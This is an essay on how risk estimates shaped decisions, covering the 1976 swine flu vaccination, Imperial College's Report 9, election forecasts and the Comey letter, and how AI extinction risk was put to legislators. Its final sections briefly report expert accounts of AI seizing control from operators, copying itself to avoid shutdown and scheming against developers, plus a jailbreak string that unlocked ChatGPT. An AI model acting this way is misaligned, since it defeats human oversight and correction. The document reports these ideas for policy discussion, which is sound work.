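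The programme could have been reasonable even if a deadly pandemic was unlikely. A 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths gives an expected 400 deaths, so spending $135 million to prevent them would cost about $340,000 per life. If the chance of spread was 20% instead of 2%, the expected number of deaths would be 4,000 and the cost about $34,000 per life. These calculations overstate the vaccine's benefit by assuming it would have prevented every death, but they also leave out everyone who would have died in a milder pandemic.

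Numbers could have helped more with timing. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, and they had to order the eggs within about two weeks. The decision whether to start vaccinating people in the autumn could have waited beyond March, but Sencer presented the two decisions as one. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the committee, had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer.

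CDC staff had a serious argument against stockpiling. The vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travellers could carry flu across the country faster than that. But this supports using a sensitive trigger for vaccination, such as a single new outbreak, rather than having no trigger. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak of an agreed size before using it.

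Cooper told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, so Ford had no estimate to revise. If the experts had told him "10%" in March, someone could have asked in July what the figure was after four more months without an outbreak.

### An epidemic that never came

Mass vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. Laboratories found nothing wrong with the vaccine. It was only after reporters had begun counting deaths that a CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a flu shot.

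After the scare, polls showed that fewer people intended to be vaccinated. Weekly vaccinations still rose, from 2.4 million in the week of the scare to 6.4 million in a week of mid-November, as more states got their clinics running. The drop in intentions therefore did not predict what people would do.

In late November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. Other cases followed, and Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk at about one death per two million, or roughly 20 deaths. That autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs, so even a tiny risk from the vaccine outweighed its benefit.

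People in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco, and CDC lost much of its reputation for being above politics. The experts who had privately put the odds of a pandemic at 2 to 20% were not wrong, because events with those odds usually don't happen. They got no credit because they had kept their estimates to themselves.

### How Report 9 arrived at half a million deaths

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London projected in *Report 9* that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. They used a microsimulation, a computer model that represents individual people in their homes, schools, workplaces and communities and simulates who infects whom.

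The main inputs were how easily the virus spreads and how often it kills. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others. An epidemic like this stops growing when about 58% of people are immune, because each case then infects only 2.4 × 42%, or about one, other person. But by then a great many people have the virus and are still passing it on, so the simulated epidemic ended only after reaching 81% of the population. The team also assumed that about 0.9% of those infected would die. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so a rough version of the calculation is

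65 million × 81% × 0.9% ≈ 474,000 deaths.

The full model, which treats age groups separately, gave 510,000.

The estimated death toll depends heavily on the fatality rate. Ferguson and colleagues tested rates from 0.25% to 1%, which give about 130,000 to 530,000 deaths in the rough calculation. They found that the relative effectiveness of different policies hardly changed across these rates, so a minister could trust the comparison between policies much more than the death toll.

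These figures are conditional projections of what would happen if people took a particular course of action. The figure of 510,000 assumed that nobody would react to the epidemic, which Ferguson and colleagues thought unlikely, so it was not a forecast. They also projected that deaths in Britain would fall to about 250,000 if the sick isolated themselves, their households went into quarantine and people over 70 avoided contact. Even then, peak demand for critical care would be eight times capacity, including extra beds. Only much stricter measures for the whole population would keep demand within capacity, and these measures might have to continue until there was a vaccine.

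Most estimates of p(doom) don't separate the danger from the response in this way. Suppose an expert thinks AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe without regulation and a 5% chance with it, and that regulation is as likely as not. Her overall estimate is

½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%.

A legislator who hears "22.5%" doesn't learn that this expert thinks regulation would lower the risk by 35 percentage points. Marcus Williams's estimate of a 70% chance of extinction is more useful in this respect, because he assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A second estimate for a world with regulation would make it even more useful.

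### What moved British ministers

Ministers were worried about hospitals well before Report 9 came out. Minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) show that on 2 March the government's emergency committee heard that the outbreak would severely disrupt the National Health Service (NHS), and discussed whether there were enough ventilators. A week later the chief scientific adviser told the committee that restrictions were meant to lower the peak so that the NHS could cope, and to reduce deaths. NHS England told the Inquiry that its analysts had spent all of 1 March with outside modellers.

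The plan at that stage was to slow the virus, not to stop it. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* (2025), it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought and that the plan risked overwhelming the health service. On 16 March, the day *Report 9* appeared, the government advised people to keep their distance from one another, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. The modelling could still have influenced these decisions, because the results in *Report 9* had already informed policy "in recent weeks".

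Individuals also mattered, though not all of them pushed for faster action. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports that the inquiry found scientific advisers did not recommend changing policy by 12 March because they did not know how far the virus had spread. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, also did not want Britain to be the first country to stop trying to contain it. PoliticsHome's *Senior Civil Servant Warned Government Had No Plan For Covid-19* describes the evidence of Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, who warned that the government lacked an adequate plan and could "kill thousands". Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, has testified that he warned Boris Johnson the same weekend that hospitals would collapse.

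Reports from northern Italy, where hospitals were already overflowing, made that collapse easy to imagine. Ferguson and colleagues explained that the situation in Italy was also part of the reason they had raised their estimate of demand for critical care to twice what planners had assumed.

On this evidence, hospital capacity probably did more than the death totals to change the policy. The health service had a limited number of beds, which gave ministers a clear cut-off that the figure of 510,000 deaths did not. It also meant that the decision didn't depend on a precise forecast. If projected demand is eight times capacity, hospitals would still need twice the beds they have even if the model overstates demand fourfold. But the modellers produced both the death totals and the projections of hospital demand, and the officials who warned ministers had often seen both, so nobody can measure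 the influence of each separately.

### Was the model wrong?

Critics of Report 9 often point out that the half a million British deaths it projected did not occur. The United Kingdom had recorded just over 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). The modellers reply that the projection assumed people would do nothing to slow the epidemic, and that people in fact did a great deal.

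On 25 March 2020, two days after the lockdown began, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths might now stay below 20,000. Some commentators took this as a retreat from his earlier estimate of 510,000. He answered that he had not changed his view of how deadly the virus was, and that the lower figure assumed the restrictions now in place. He was right about the difference between the two figures. But because the country did lock down, the lower figure could be checked, and it was much too low, as more than 40,000 people had died by July.

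Other critics attacked the model's computer code. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon later published files in *CovidSim Report 9* that reproduce the report's tables, and an independent checker certified them. This addresses the suspicion that the results could not be reproduced, but it is not evidence that the model's assumptions were right.

The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Frightened people stay at home without being told to, and many in Britain did so before 23 March. Comparing the lockdown with the projected 510,000 deaths therefore credits the legal order with precautions that people would have taken anyway. This criticism holds even though the projection was conditional, because the condition was unrealistic. A more useful baseline would have been an epidemic in which people protected themselves but the government ordered nothing.

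Some critics accept the model but say that ministers relied on it too heavily. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, thought the government had neglected economics and the other social sciences. He gave a lecture titled with the question of whether it had followed "the science or the sciences", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 10 October 2023* (2023). Report 9 covered deaths and hospital beds, and states that it did not consider the economic effects of either strategy. The inquiry found that ministers, who were responsible for weighing those effects, had not given their scientific advisers clear objectives. It also found that all four governments of the United Kingdom had given too little consideration to the harm that restrictions would do to vulnerable people. It nevertheless rejected the claim that the lockdown was a mistake,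 and concluded that imposing it a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July.

### Scoring a warning that people heed

Once a government acts on a projection of what will happen if it does nothing, nobody can observe whether the projection was right. The 235,000 recorded deaths are compatible with a true figure of 510,000 for an uncontrolled epidemic, but also with a much lower one. The inquiry's figure of 23,000 has the same weakness because it also comes from a model of events that did not happen.

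Researchers can still check parts of such a warning. They can compare the assumed fatality rate with later surveys of how many people had been infected, and they can look at places that acted later, although those places differ in other ways. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in 2026 that healthcare systems had come close to collapse even with restrictions in place. Concluding from this that an uncontrolled epidemic would have overwhelmed them takes much less guesswork than estimating how many people it would have killed.

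The 1976 programme is easier to judge, because vaccination cannot have made swine flu disappear. Mass vaccination began after more than seven months with no further sign of the virus spreading between people. If the virus had started to spread in October and vaccination had stopped it early, many people would probably still have called the programme a waste. Advocates of AI regulation would face a similar difficulty if a law worked. They could reduce it by stating in advance which smaller events they expect with the law and which they expect without it.

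### Knowing when to change course

In 1976 officials worked out what the programme would cost, how many doses it needed and how many people might die in the worst case, but left out how likely the worst case was, which Mathews had asked for. Sencer, who put the case to his superiors, also wanted to run the programme. His memo offered four options, and he framed three of them so that his readers would reject them. In 2020 ministers got their figures from modellers who would not be running the policy, and a committee of other specialists reviewed the modelling. The figures covered several options, including doing nothing.

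Neither government decided in advance what would make it change course. Ferguson and colleagues had simulated versions of such a rule, including one in which the government would impose restrictions when critical care units diagnosed more than 100 new cases in a week and lift them when the number fell below 50. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the UK's four governments had a strategy for when or how to end the lockdown at the time they began it. England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July, despite advice that this was high-risk, and planned very little for a second wave.

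Neustadt and Fineberg would have liked the experts of 1976 to argue in probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They doubted that many doctors would agree to this, so as the next best thing they advised officials to ask their experts Alexander's question before making a decision: what evidence would make you change this plan, and what would you do instead? Experts can answer that question even if they refuse to give a number.

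## Election forecasts and the people who acted on them

Unlike the flu experts, American election forecasters readily give numbers. From 2008 on, websites such as FiveThirtyEight, founded by the journalist Nate Silver, published each presidential candidate's chance of winning and updated it throughout the campaign. Millions of people saw these figures, and many of them had to decide whether to vote. In 2016 the head of the FBI, who believed he already knew who would win, had a much harder decision to make.

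### From a small lead to a large chance

A forecaster averages many polls to estimate each candidate's share of the vote, often adding information about the economy and past elections. The forecaster also estimates the standard error of the lead, a measure of how far off it is likely to be. If errors follow a bell curve, the leading candidate's chance of winning is

Φ(lead ÷ standard error),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard errors above its centre. Suppose a candidate leads by 52% to 48%, and this 4-point lead has a standard error of 4 points. The lead is then one standard error, and Φ(1) is about 84%. She loses only if the polls overstate her lead by more than one standard error, which happens about 16% of the time.

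The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's forecasts, discusses two ways of reporting the same poll in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?* (2020). Newspapers used to report that a candidate had 52% support, with a margin of error of 4 points, and call the race a statistical dead heat. The same data can be reported as an 84% chance of winning, which sounds like a different race. Gelman thinks that even someone who understands probability perfectly has to wrestle with this.

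The chance of winning also depends heavily on the standard error, which is hard to estimate. With the same 4-point lead, a standard error of 2 points gives a 98% chance and one of 8 points gives 69%. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, cite research showing that the true error of polls is often about twice the sampling error pollsters report. They say this is why so many forecasters in 2016 gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of beating Donald Trump.

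### Reading 87% as a landslide

Most people are used to seeing election results as vote shares, where even 60% is a landslide. To find out whether people read chances of winning the same way, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes asked 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of the respondent's views. Respondents were shown that candidate's projected vote share, chance of winning, or both. The two figures were equivalent, so 55% of the vote, for example, corresponded to an 87% chance of winning.

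| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| Correct answer in both cases | 55% | 87% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a lead of about 29 points instead of 10. They were also 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win. About 9% of them gave a vote share within a point of the chance they had just read, which suggests they confused the two.

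Silver said the paper should not have been published, because its respondents were underconfident. Gelman could find no evidence for this, but the table contains some. People who read "87%" put the chance of winning at only 70%. They were underconfident about who would win but far too confident that the result would not be close. The second mistake matters more if people decide whether to vote by how close they expect the race to be.

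Vote shares also mislead people, but in the other direction. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* describes an experiment by Oleg Urminsky and Luxi Shen in which people who read that Clinton would get 53% of the vote guessed that she had a 62% chance of winning. The correct figure was 85%. *High Chances and Close Margins* reports the same discrepancy between the two formats across five studies.

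The misreading also occurs with real forecasts. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed voters The Economist's forecast of the 2022 French presidential election in the week before the first round. The 2,934 respondents saw projected vote shares, each candidate's chance of reaching the second round, a description of that chance in words, some combination of these, or nothing. Seeing vote shares made people's predictions of the vote more accurate. Seeing chances made those predictions less accurate, and seeing only the chances raised the share people expected for Emmanuel Macron by almost 5 points. When people saw both, the errors tended to cancel out, and they got better at naming the two candidates who would go through. Descriptions in words had little effect either way.

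### The voting game

The standard model of voting explains why a forecast might keep people at home. A person should vote if

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*,

where *P* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit if the better candidate wins, *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and *C* is the cost in time and trouble. A forecast of 90% could persuade people that *P* is practically zero. In a large electorate *P* is always tiny, but Gelman argues that it can still matter to people who care about others. Doubling the number of voters roughly halves *P*, but it also doubles the number of people who benefit, so *P* × *B* stays about the same.

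Westwood and colleagues tested the effect with a game. Each of 1,171 participants started with $15 and played five rounds on one of two teams. Voting for their team cost $1. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote in each round, they saw their team's projected vote share and chance of winning, which the researchers had set at random.

Participants voted less as the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect. In follow-up games, participants behaved the same way whatever the size of the group, so they weren't calculating the chance that their own vote would decide the result. They seem to have voted less because the result looked settled.

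This is unusually direct evidence that people respond to the size of a probability. The researchers varied only the figures, the decision cost money, and more extreme probabilities changed it more. But the effect is modest, even though the game had few other influences on the decision, with no campaign, no party loyalty and little sense of duty.

### Turnout in real elections

Westwood and colleagues acknowledge that this game doesn't prove an effect on real turnout. In their survey, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever format they had seen. Urminsky and Shen combined four of their studies, with 854 people in total, and found no significant effect on intentions to vote. *Projecting Confidence* replies that when nearly everyone says they will vote, a survey can't detect who would stay at home. Both sides could be right, because 854 people are too few to reveal an effect of one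 or two points, which would be enough to decide a close election.

Other evidence is mixed. In elections from 1952 to 2016, Americans who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. When voters in French overseas territories could see exit polls from the mainland before voting, turnout was 12 percentage points lower. But exit polls leave much less doubt than a forecast does, so this shows only that fewer people vote when they think they know the result. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues ran a forecasting website during the 2022 US governors' elections and found that its charts slightly increased people's intention to take part.

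Urminsky also points out that readers misread forecasts least when doing so could cause the most harm. In a very close race, the chance of winning is near 50% and doesn't look like a landslide. If one candidate is far ahead, readers exaggerate the lead, but a great many of them would have to stay at home to change the result. The misreading is dangerous when a race looks lopsided but turns out to be close, as in 2016, when forecasts gave Clinton a 70 to 99% chance and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points. Clinton said afterwards that people had apologised to her for not voting because they thought she didn't need them. But Messing concedes in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* that the research "cannot definitively say" whether forecasts were decisive.

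A forecasting error on election night in 2018 gives better evidence that people act on forecasts. FiveThirtyEight's live model mishandled partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. On PredictIt, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the Republicans' chances rose above 50%. Yields on US government bonds also rose briefly, by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Some traders may have misread the partial counts themselves, but the timing suggests that others were following the model.

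### James Comey's letter

James Comey, the director of the FBI, announced in July 2016 that he would not recommend charges against Clinton for using a private email server as secretary of state. He then told Congress that the investigation was over. In late September, agents on another case found hundreds of thousands of emails, including some between Clinton and an aide, on a laptop belonging to the aide's husband. FBI headquarters did almost nothing about them for a month. On 28 October, 11 days before the election, Comey wrote to Congress that the FBI had found emails that appeared relevant.

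The fullest account of this decision is *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. It lists nine considerations in the FBI's discussions, including an "implicit assumption" that Clinton would win. Comey thought that if he kept quiet and the emails proved important, the public would see her as an illegitimate president and accuse the FBI of a cover-up. The department's leaders advised against sending the letter, and its practice was to avoid actions that could affect an imminent election. The watchdog found no evidence of political bias, but called the letter a serious error of judgement.

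Comey gave differing accounts of how much his assumption that Clinton would win had mattered. He first told investigators that he had consciously tried to ignore the polls. In a later interview, he said he was "sure" the assumption had influenced him. In his memoir, he wrote that it was "entirely possible" he would have worried less about Clinton's legitimacy in a closer race, then added "But I don't know" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2018). He told ABC News that the assumption must have been a factor (Effron and Keneally, 2018).

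Believing that Clinton would win could have affected Comey's decision in two ways. It could have made silence look more dangerous, because silence could make her presidency illegitimate only if she won. This effect is limited, since raising her chance from 70% to 99% raises the expected harm by only about 40%. It could also have made the letter look harmless, because a letter that might easily change the result at 70% can hardly change it at 99%. Comey suggested that he may have been unconsciously "consoled" by the thought that the letter would make no difference. But when a colleague asked whether it might help to elect Trump, he answered that he could not consider that at all.

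The case is fairly good evidence that an unexamined belief about what is likely can influence a major decision. It is weaker evidence that a different belief would have led Comey to act differently. When investigators asked what he would have done if Clinton had been expected to lose by 20 points, he said he thought he would still have disclosed the emails, though the matter might have attracted less interest. He also told ABC News that he would send the letter again even knowing that it would help Trump. But he was describing his motives long afterwards, when he had strong reason to defend the decision.

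The case is even weaker as evidence about forecasts. Comey wrote that he had "assumed from media polling" that Clinton would win, and told the watchdog that he had assumed it "like the rest of the world". James Baker, the FBI's top lawyer, recalled someone saying that she was ahead in the polls. None of these accounts includes a probability. Forecasts probably contributed to the general confidence that Clinton would win, but her lead in the polls would have contributed to it even without forecasts.

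A numerical forecast might even have helped. Comey treated a likely Clinton win as a sure one, much like the security officials who were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they felt certain. If someone at the meeting had said that Trump had a 30% chance, the figure in the most cautious forecasts, the group would have had to discuss how the letter would affect a race that was still open.

### Why a forecaster's record takes so long to build

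If Comey had consulted the forecasts, he would have had little basis for choosing between 70% and 99%. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate how many elections it would take to identify a good forecaster. They compare a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time, which matches FiveThirtyEight's three correct calls out of four, with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead (75% × 50%) and a 12.5% chance of being behind (25% × 50%). Otherwise they are level. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

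Checking the exact percentages takes far longer. If a candidate's true chance were 89% in every election, a forecaster who always said "89%" would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than one who always said "85%".

Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, which might seem to solve the problem. But when polls are wrong in one state, they tend to be wrong in the same direction in others. If a forecaster predicts *N* states in each of *T* elections, and the correlation between success in one state and success in another is *ρ*, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

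*σ*²(1 − *ρ*) / (*N* × *T*) + *σ*²*ρ* / *T*,

where *σ*² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 51 results from one election are worth only about two independent ones. Even with state results, Grimmer and colleagues' simulations needed 14 to 22 elections to distinguish a perfect forecaster from four rivals by the accuracy of their probabilities.

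One of forecasters' two main answers is to use more races. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) pools forecasts for president, senator and governor from 2004 to 2022 to get a larger record. Grimmer and colleagues reply that skill in other races may not carry over to presidential ones. That is possible, but a forecaster with a bad record on hundreds of Senate races would surely deserve less trust on the presidency.

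The other answer is to check whether a forecast is consistent with itself. According to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to give later. A candidate with a 90% chance should lose one time in ten, and one whose chance has fallen to 10% should lose nine times in ten, so a fall from 90% to 10% should happen at most one time in nine (0.1 ÷ 0.9). Forecasters whose numbers swing more often than this are making a mistake, and others can discover it before the election. A forecast can pass this test without being informative, though, as it would if the forecaster said "50%" until the votes were in.

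Grimmer and colleagues' result matters less to some users than one might expect from its huge numbers. A campaign that would make the same choice at 85% and 89% doesn't need to know which is right, but it does need to know whether a figure near 90% should really be 70%. The presidential record is too short to settle that with confidence either.

### The 2024 forecasts

Grimmer made this argument publicly two months before the 2024 election, writing that forecasts involved "far less precision and far more punditry" than forecasters admit (quoted in Political Wire's *Don't Trust the Election Forecasts*, 2024). A Washington Monthly columnist complained that people were again obsessing over the slightest changes in Silver's figures, and quoted Silver's warning after 2016 that people associate numbers with precision. A forecaster who had given Clinton a 98% chance of winning has gone further,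 arguing in an article for the Center for Politics that marketing such probabilities to the general public does it a disservice.

The last forecasts from Silver and FiveThirtyEight put the 2024 race at almost exactly even, while traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave Trump a chance of about 60%. When he won, enthusiasts for prediction markets claimed vindication. One result can't support much of a claim. Someone who had thought the two figures equally credible should afterwards have given the market's figure a probability of

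0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%,

up from 50%.

In *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people reacted to displays of the vote count on election night in 2024. The displays slightly reduced belief that there was evidence of fraud, but the people interviewed had mixed views on whether live forecasts were useful.

### When there is no next election

Estimates of the risk of human extinction have an even shorter track record than election forecasts, and waiting would barely help show which are accurate. Extinction would be the strongest evidence against a low estimate, but nobody would be left to use it. Survival would favor a low estimate only slightly. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and another gives 1%, so they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance. If humanity survives, someone who had found the two equally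 credible should raise the probability of the second expert's figure from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%.

Smaller catastrophes are easier to score if forecasters define them well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. People could argue in the same way over what counts as "loss of control" of AI.

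Nobody seems to have tested whether people misread catastrophe estimates the way they misread a candidate's chance of winning. They can't confuse these estimates with a vote share, but they could take "10%" to mean that a tenth of humanity would die, especially since one expert panel forecast the chance of an event that kills over 10% of people. Players in the voting game gave up when the result looked settled, and a legislator who hears that catastrophe is 99% likely might give up too.

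The consistency test does apply to estimates of AI risk. An expert who says "10%" today but expects to say "20%" next year, once more capable systems have appeared, should already be saying about 20%. A legislator needs no knowledge of AI to ask whether an expert expects to change their estimate.

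## How AI risk was put to legislators before September 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023, which campaigners like to show legislators, is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. It gives no probability. The signatories include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a member of Congress, Ted Lieu.

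The statement gives no probability, which made it easier for people to agree to. Scientists who put the risk at 2% and at 50% can both sign it, and so can someone like Stuart Russell, who won't state a probability. It also doesn't explain how AI could kill everyone or what governments should do about it, so a legislator who reads it learns who is worried but has to ask about the rest.

### A senator asks for p(doom)

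Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, asked experts for numbers. On 6 December 2023 he and three colleagues held a private forum on "doomsday scenarios", the eighth of nine on AI, with 17 participants from universities, companies and campaign groups. In the text of his speech, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked for something better than the usual comparisons with electricity and nuclear power. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that he then gave everyone thirty seconds to state their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work.

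Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, gave a double-digit figure. But he told Miller that he saw little use in an exact number, because the odds of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) and Russian roulette (about 17%) were all "unacceptably high". His advice was therefore the same across that range.

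Russell rejected the question, saying the threat is "not a probability, it's a decision problem" because people are deciding what will happen rather than predicting the weather. His objection doesn't apply to a pair of estimates, one with regulation and one without. Schumer did not ask for these, though thirty seconds would have been enough to give both.

Several people said zero. Russell said they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and he was surprised that senators had invited them. He was an opponent in this argument, and nobody has published a list of the answers against which to check his account. Some people with a financial interest in AI have also acknowledged the danger. OpenAI's representative described his team's work on catastrophic risk in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), and the heads of three leading companies had signed the extinction statement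 six months earlier. Still, a senator who heard "zero" and "double digits" within a few minutes could not tell whether each answer reflected expertise or financial interest.

The senators said little about the numbers afterwards. *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) draws four conclusions, including that alignment research is key to reducing existential risk and that the government should support it, but mentions no probability. But Todd Young, a Republican co-host, told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday" and that he wanted a method for measuring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. The nine forums, with more than 150 experts in all, informed a policy roadmap by the Senate AI Working Group.

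### What the experts put in writing

The participants could explain themselves at more length in written statements. Among those by Bourgon, Bengio, Russell and three sceptics, the only estimate of the chance of extinction came from a sceptic. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, wanted to show how such an estimate should be made. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he divided one scenario for the next hundred years into three steps. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity (less than a 0.1% chance), other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%), and it gains the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). Multiplying gives

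0.1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 10 million.

Readers can see which step to dispute, which they can't do with a bare "10%". But disagreements about the steps compound. Someone who thinks each step is ten times likelier gets 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure. In a world of eight billion people, that raises expected deaths from 800 to 800,000. The steps also depend on one another, since a system capable of planning to wipe out humanity is probably better than most at avoiding detection. The product also covers only one route to extinction, not the total risk. Ng called the calculation an illustration with debatable assumptions and asked Congress to fund government agencies to do the work properly.

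The three most worried experts described mechanisms instead. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) explained that developers grow AI systems rather than build them, so when they look inside a finished system they see trillions of numbers and cannot tell why it behaves as it does. He argued that humans drove other species extinct without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed, and that a more capable AI could do the same to humans. He called extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. This wording expresses a probability without a number and includes a condition, so a legislator can see what would have to change.

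*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) listed three ways an AI system could end up with harmful goals. Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Developers could try to give it safe goals and fail, as they had with ChatGPT, which would answer any question if a user first typed a certain string of characters. Or a system trained with rewards could come to seek the reward itself, and take control from its operators to keep rewarding itself. Such a system might copy itself around the world like a computer worm to avoid shutdown. Bengio called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one".

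Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, compared the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. He gave the example of social media companies, which had set simple algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms had learned to manipulate users. He quoted the extinction statement and judged that carrying on with so little understanding was "an unacceptable risk".

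Two others thought the forum had the wrong focus. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, objected in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023) that hypothetical threats are "unprovable and unfalsifiable". She pointed out that legislators who worried about nuclear war had seen what nuclear weapons do, but nobody had comparable evidence about AI. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios* (2023) that talk of "God-like AI" conveys a narrative rather than facts. She recalled the fear that a particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

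| Statement | How likely a catastrophe is | What Congress should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | 1 in 10 million over 100 years, for one scenario | Fund agencies to quantify risks; make large platforms disclose more |
| Bourgon | Extinction "most likely" if smarter-than-human AI comes before alignment | License the most advanced AI, register chips, lead a global coalition |
| Bengio | "A distinct possibility" | Make developers show that dangerous systems are safe before fully training them |
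| Russell | "An unacceptable risk" | Make developers prove safety before release |
| Haven | No estimate | Legislate on present harms; require testing and reporting |
| Omaar | No estimate | Explore an institute that watches for signs of AGI |

These experts disagreed about the risk by several orders of magnitude, yet Bourgon and Haven both wanted Congress to require testing. A legislator could vote for that without deciding whose estimate was right. She would need at least a rough estimate before voting for Bourgon's licences or for a ban. The rule Bengio and Russell proposed depends less on her estimate, because it makes the developer show that a system is safe. But a legislator who believed Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million would reasonably think even that rule was a waste of effort.

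### Seventy briefings in Britain

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British legislators from several parties for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of advanced AI. A little over a third were members of the House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that most were only slightly familiar with AI. One assistant told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

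A policy adviser from a campaign group writes that if she just tells a legislator that AI poses an extinction risk, the likely reply is "How so?", and she lacks the standing to answer that convincingly. So she reads out the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and hands over the list of signatories. Legislators scan the page and sometimes remark on a name, such as Bill Gates. She then explains what worries these people. Some legislators suspect that company heads are exaggerating to attract investment. She answers that people have been willing to give up jobs or money to speak freely, citing Hinton, who left Google, and employees who were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares.

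Examples of AI behaving badly also helped, though she says they only partly made up for legislators' unimpressive experiences with chatbots. She used a study by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which AI models schemed against their developers, along with a two-minute video and a newspaper article about it. Legislators often asked to keep the press cuttings she brought. The percentages among her main talking points come from polls, including one in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

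She also advises against too much detail, because people can find an argument persuasive in the meeting but forget it soon after. That fits the experiments in which people remembered a story the next day but not a statistic. Legislators have another reason to want something memorable, since they may have to explain to voters and colleagues why they supported the campaign.

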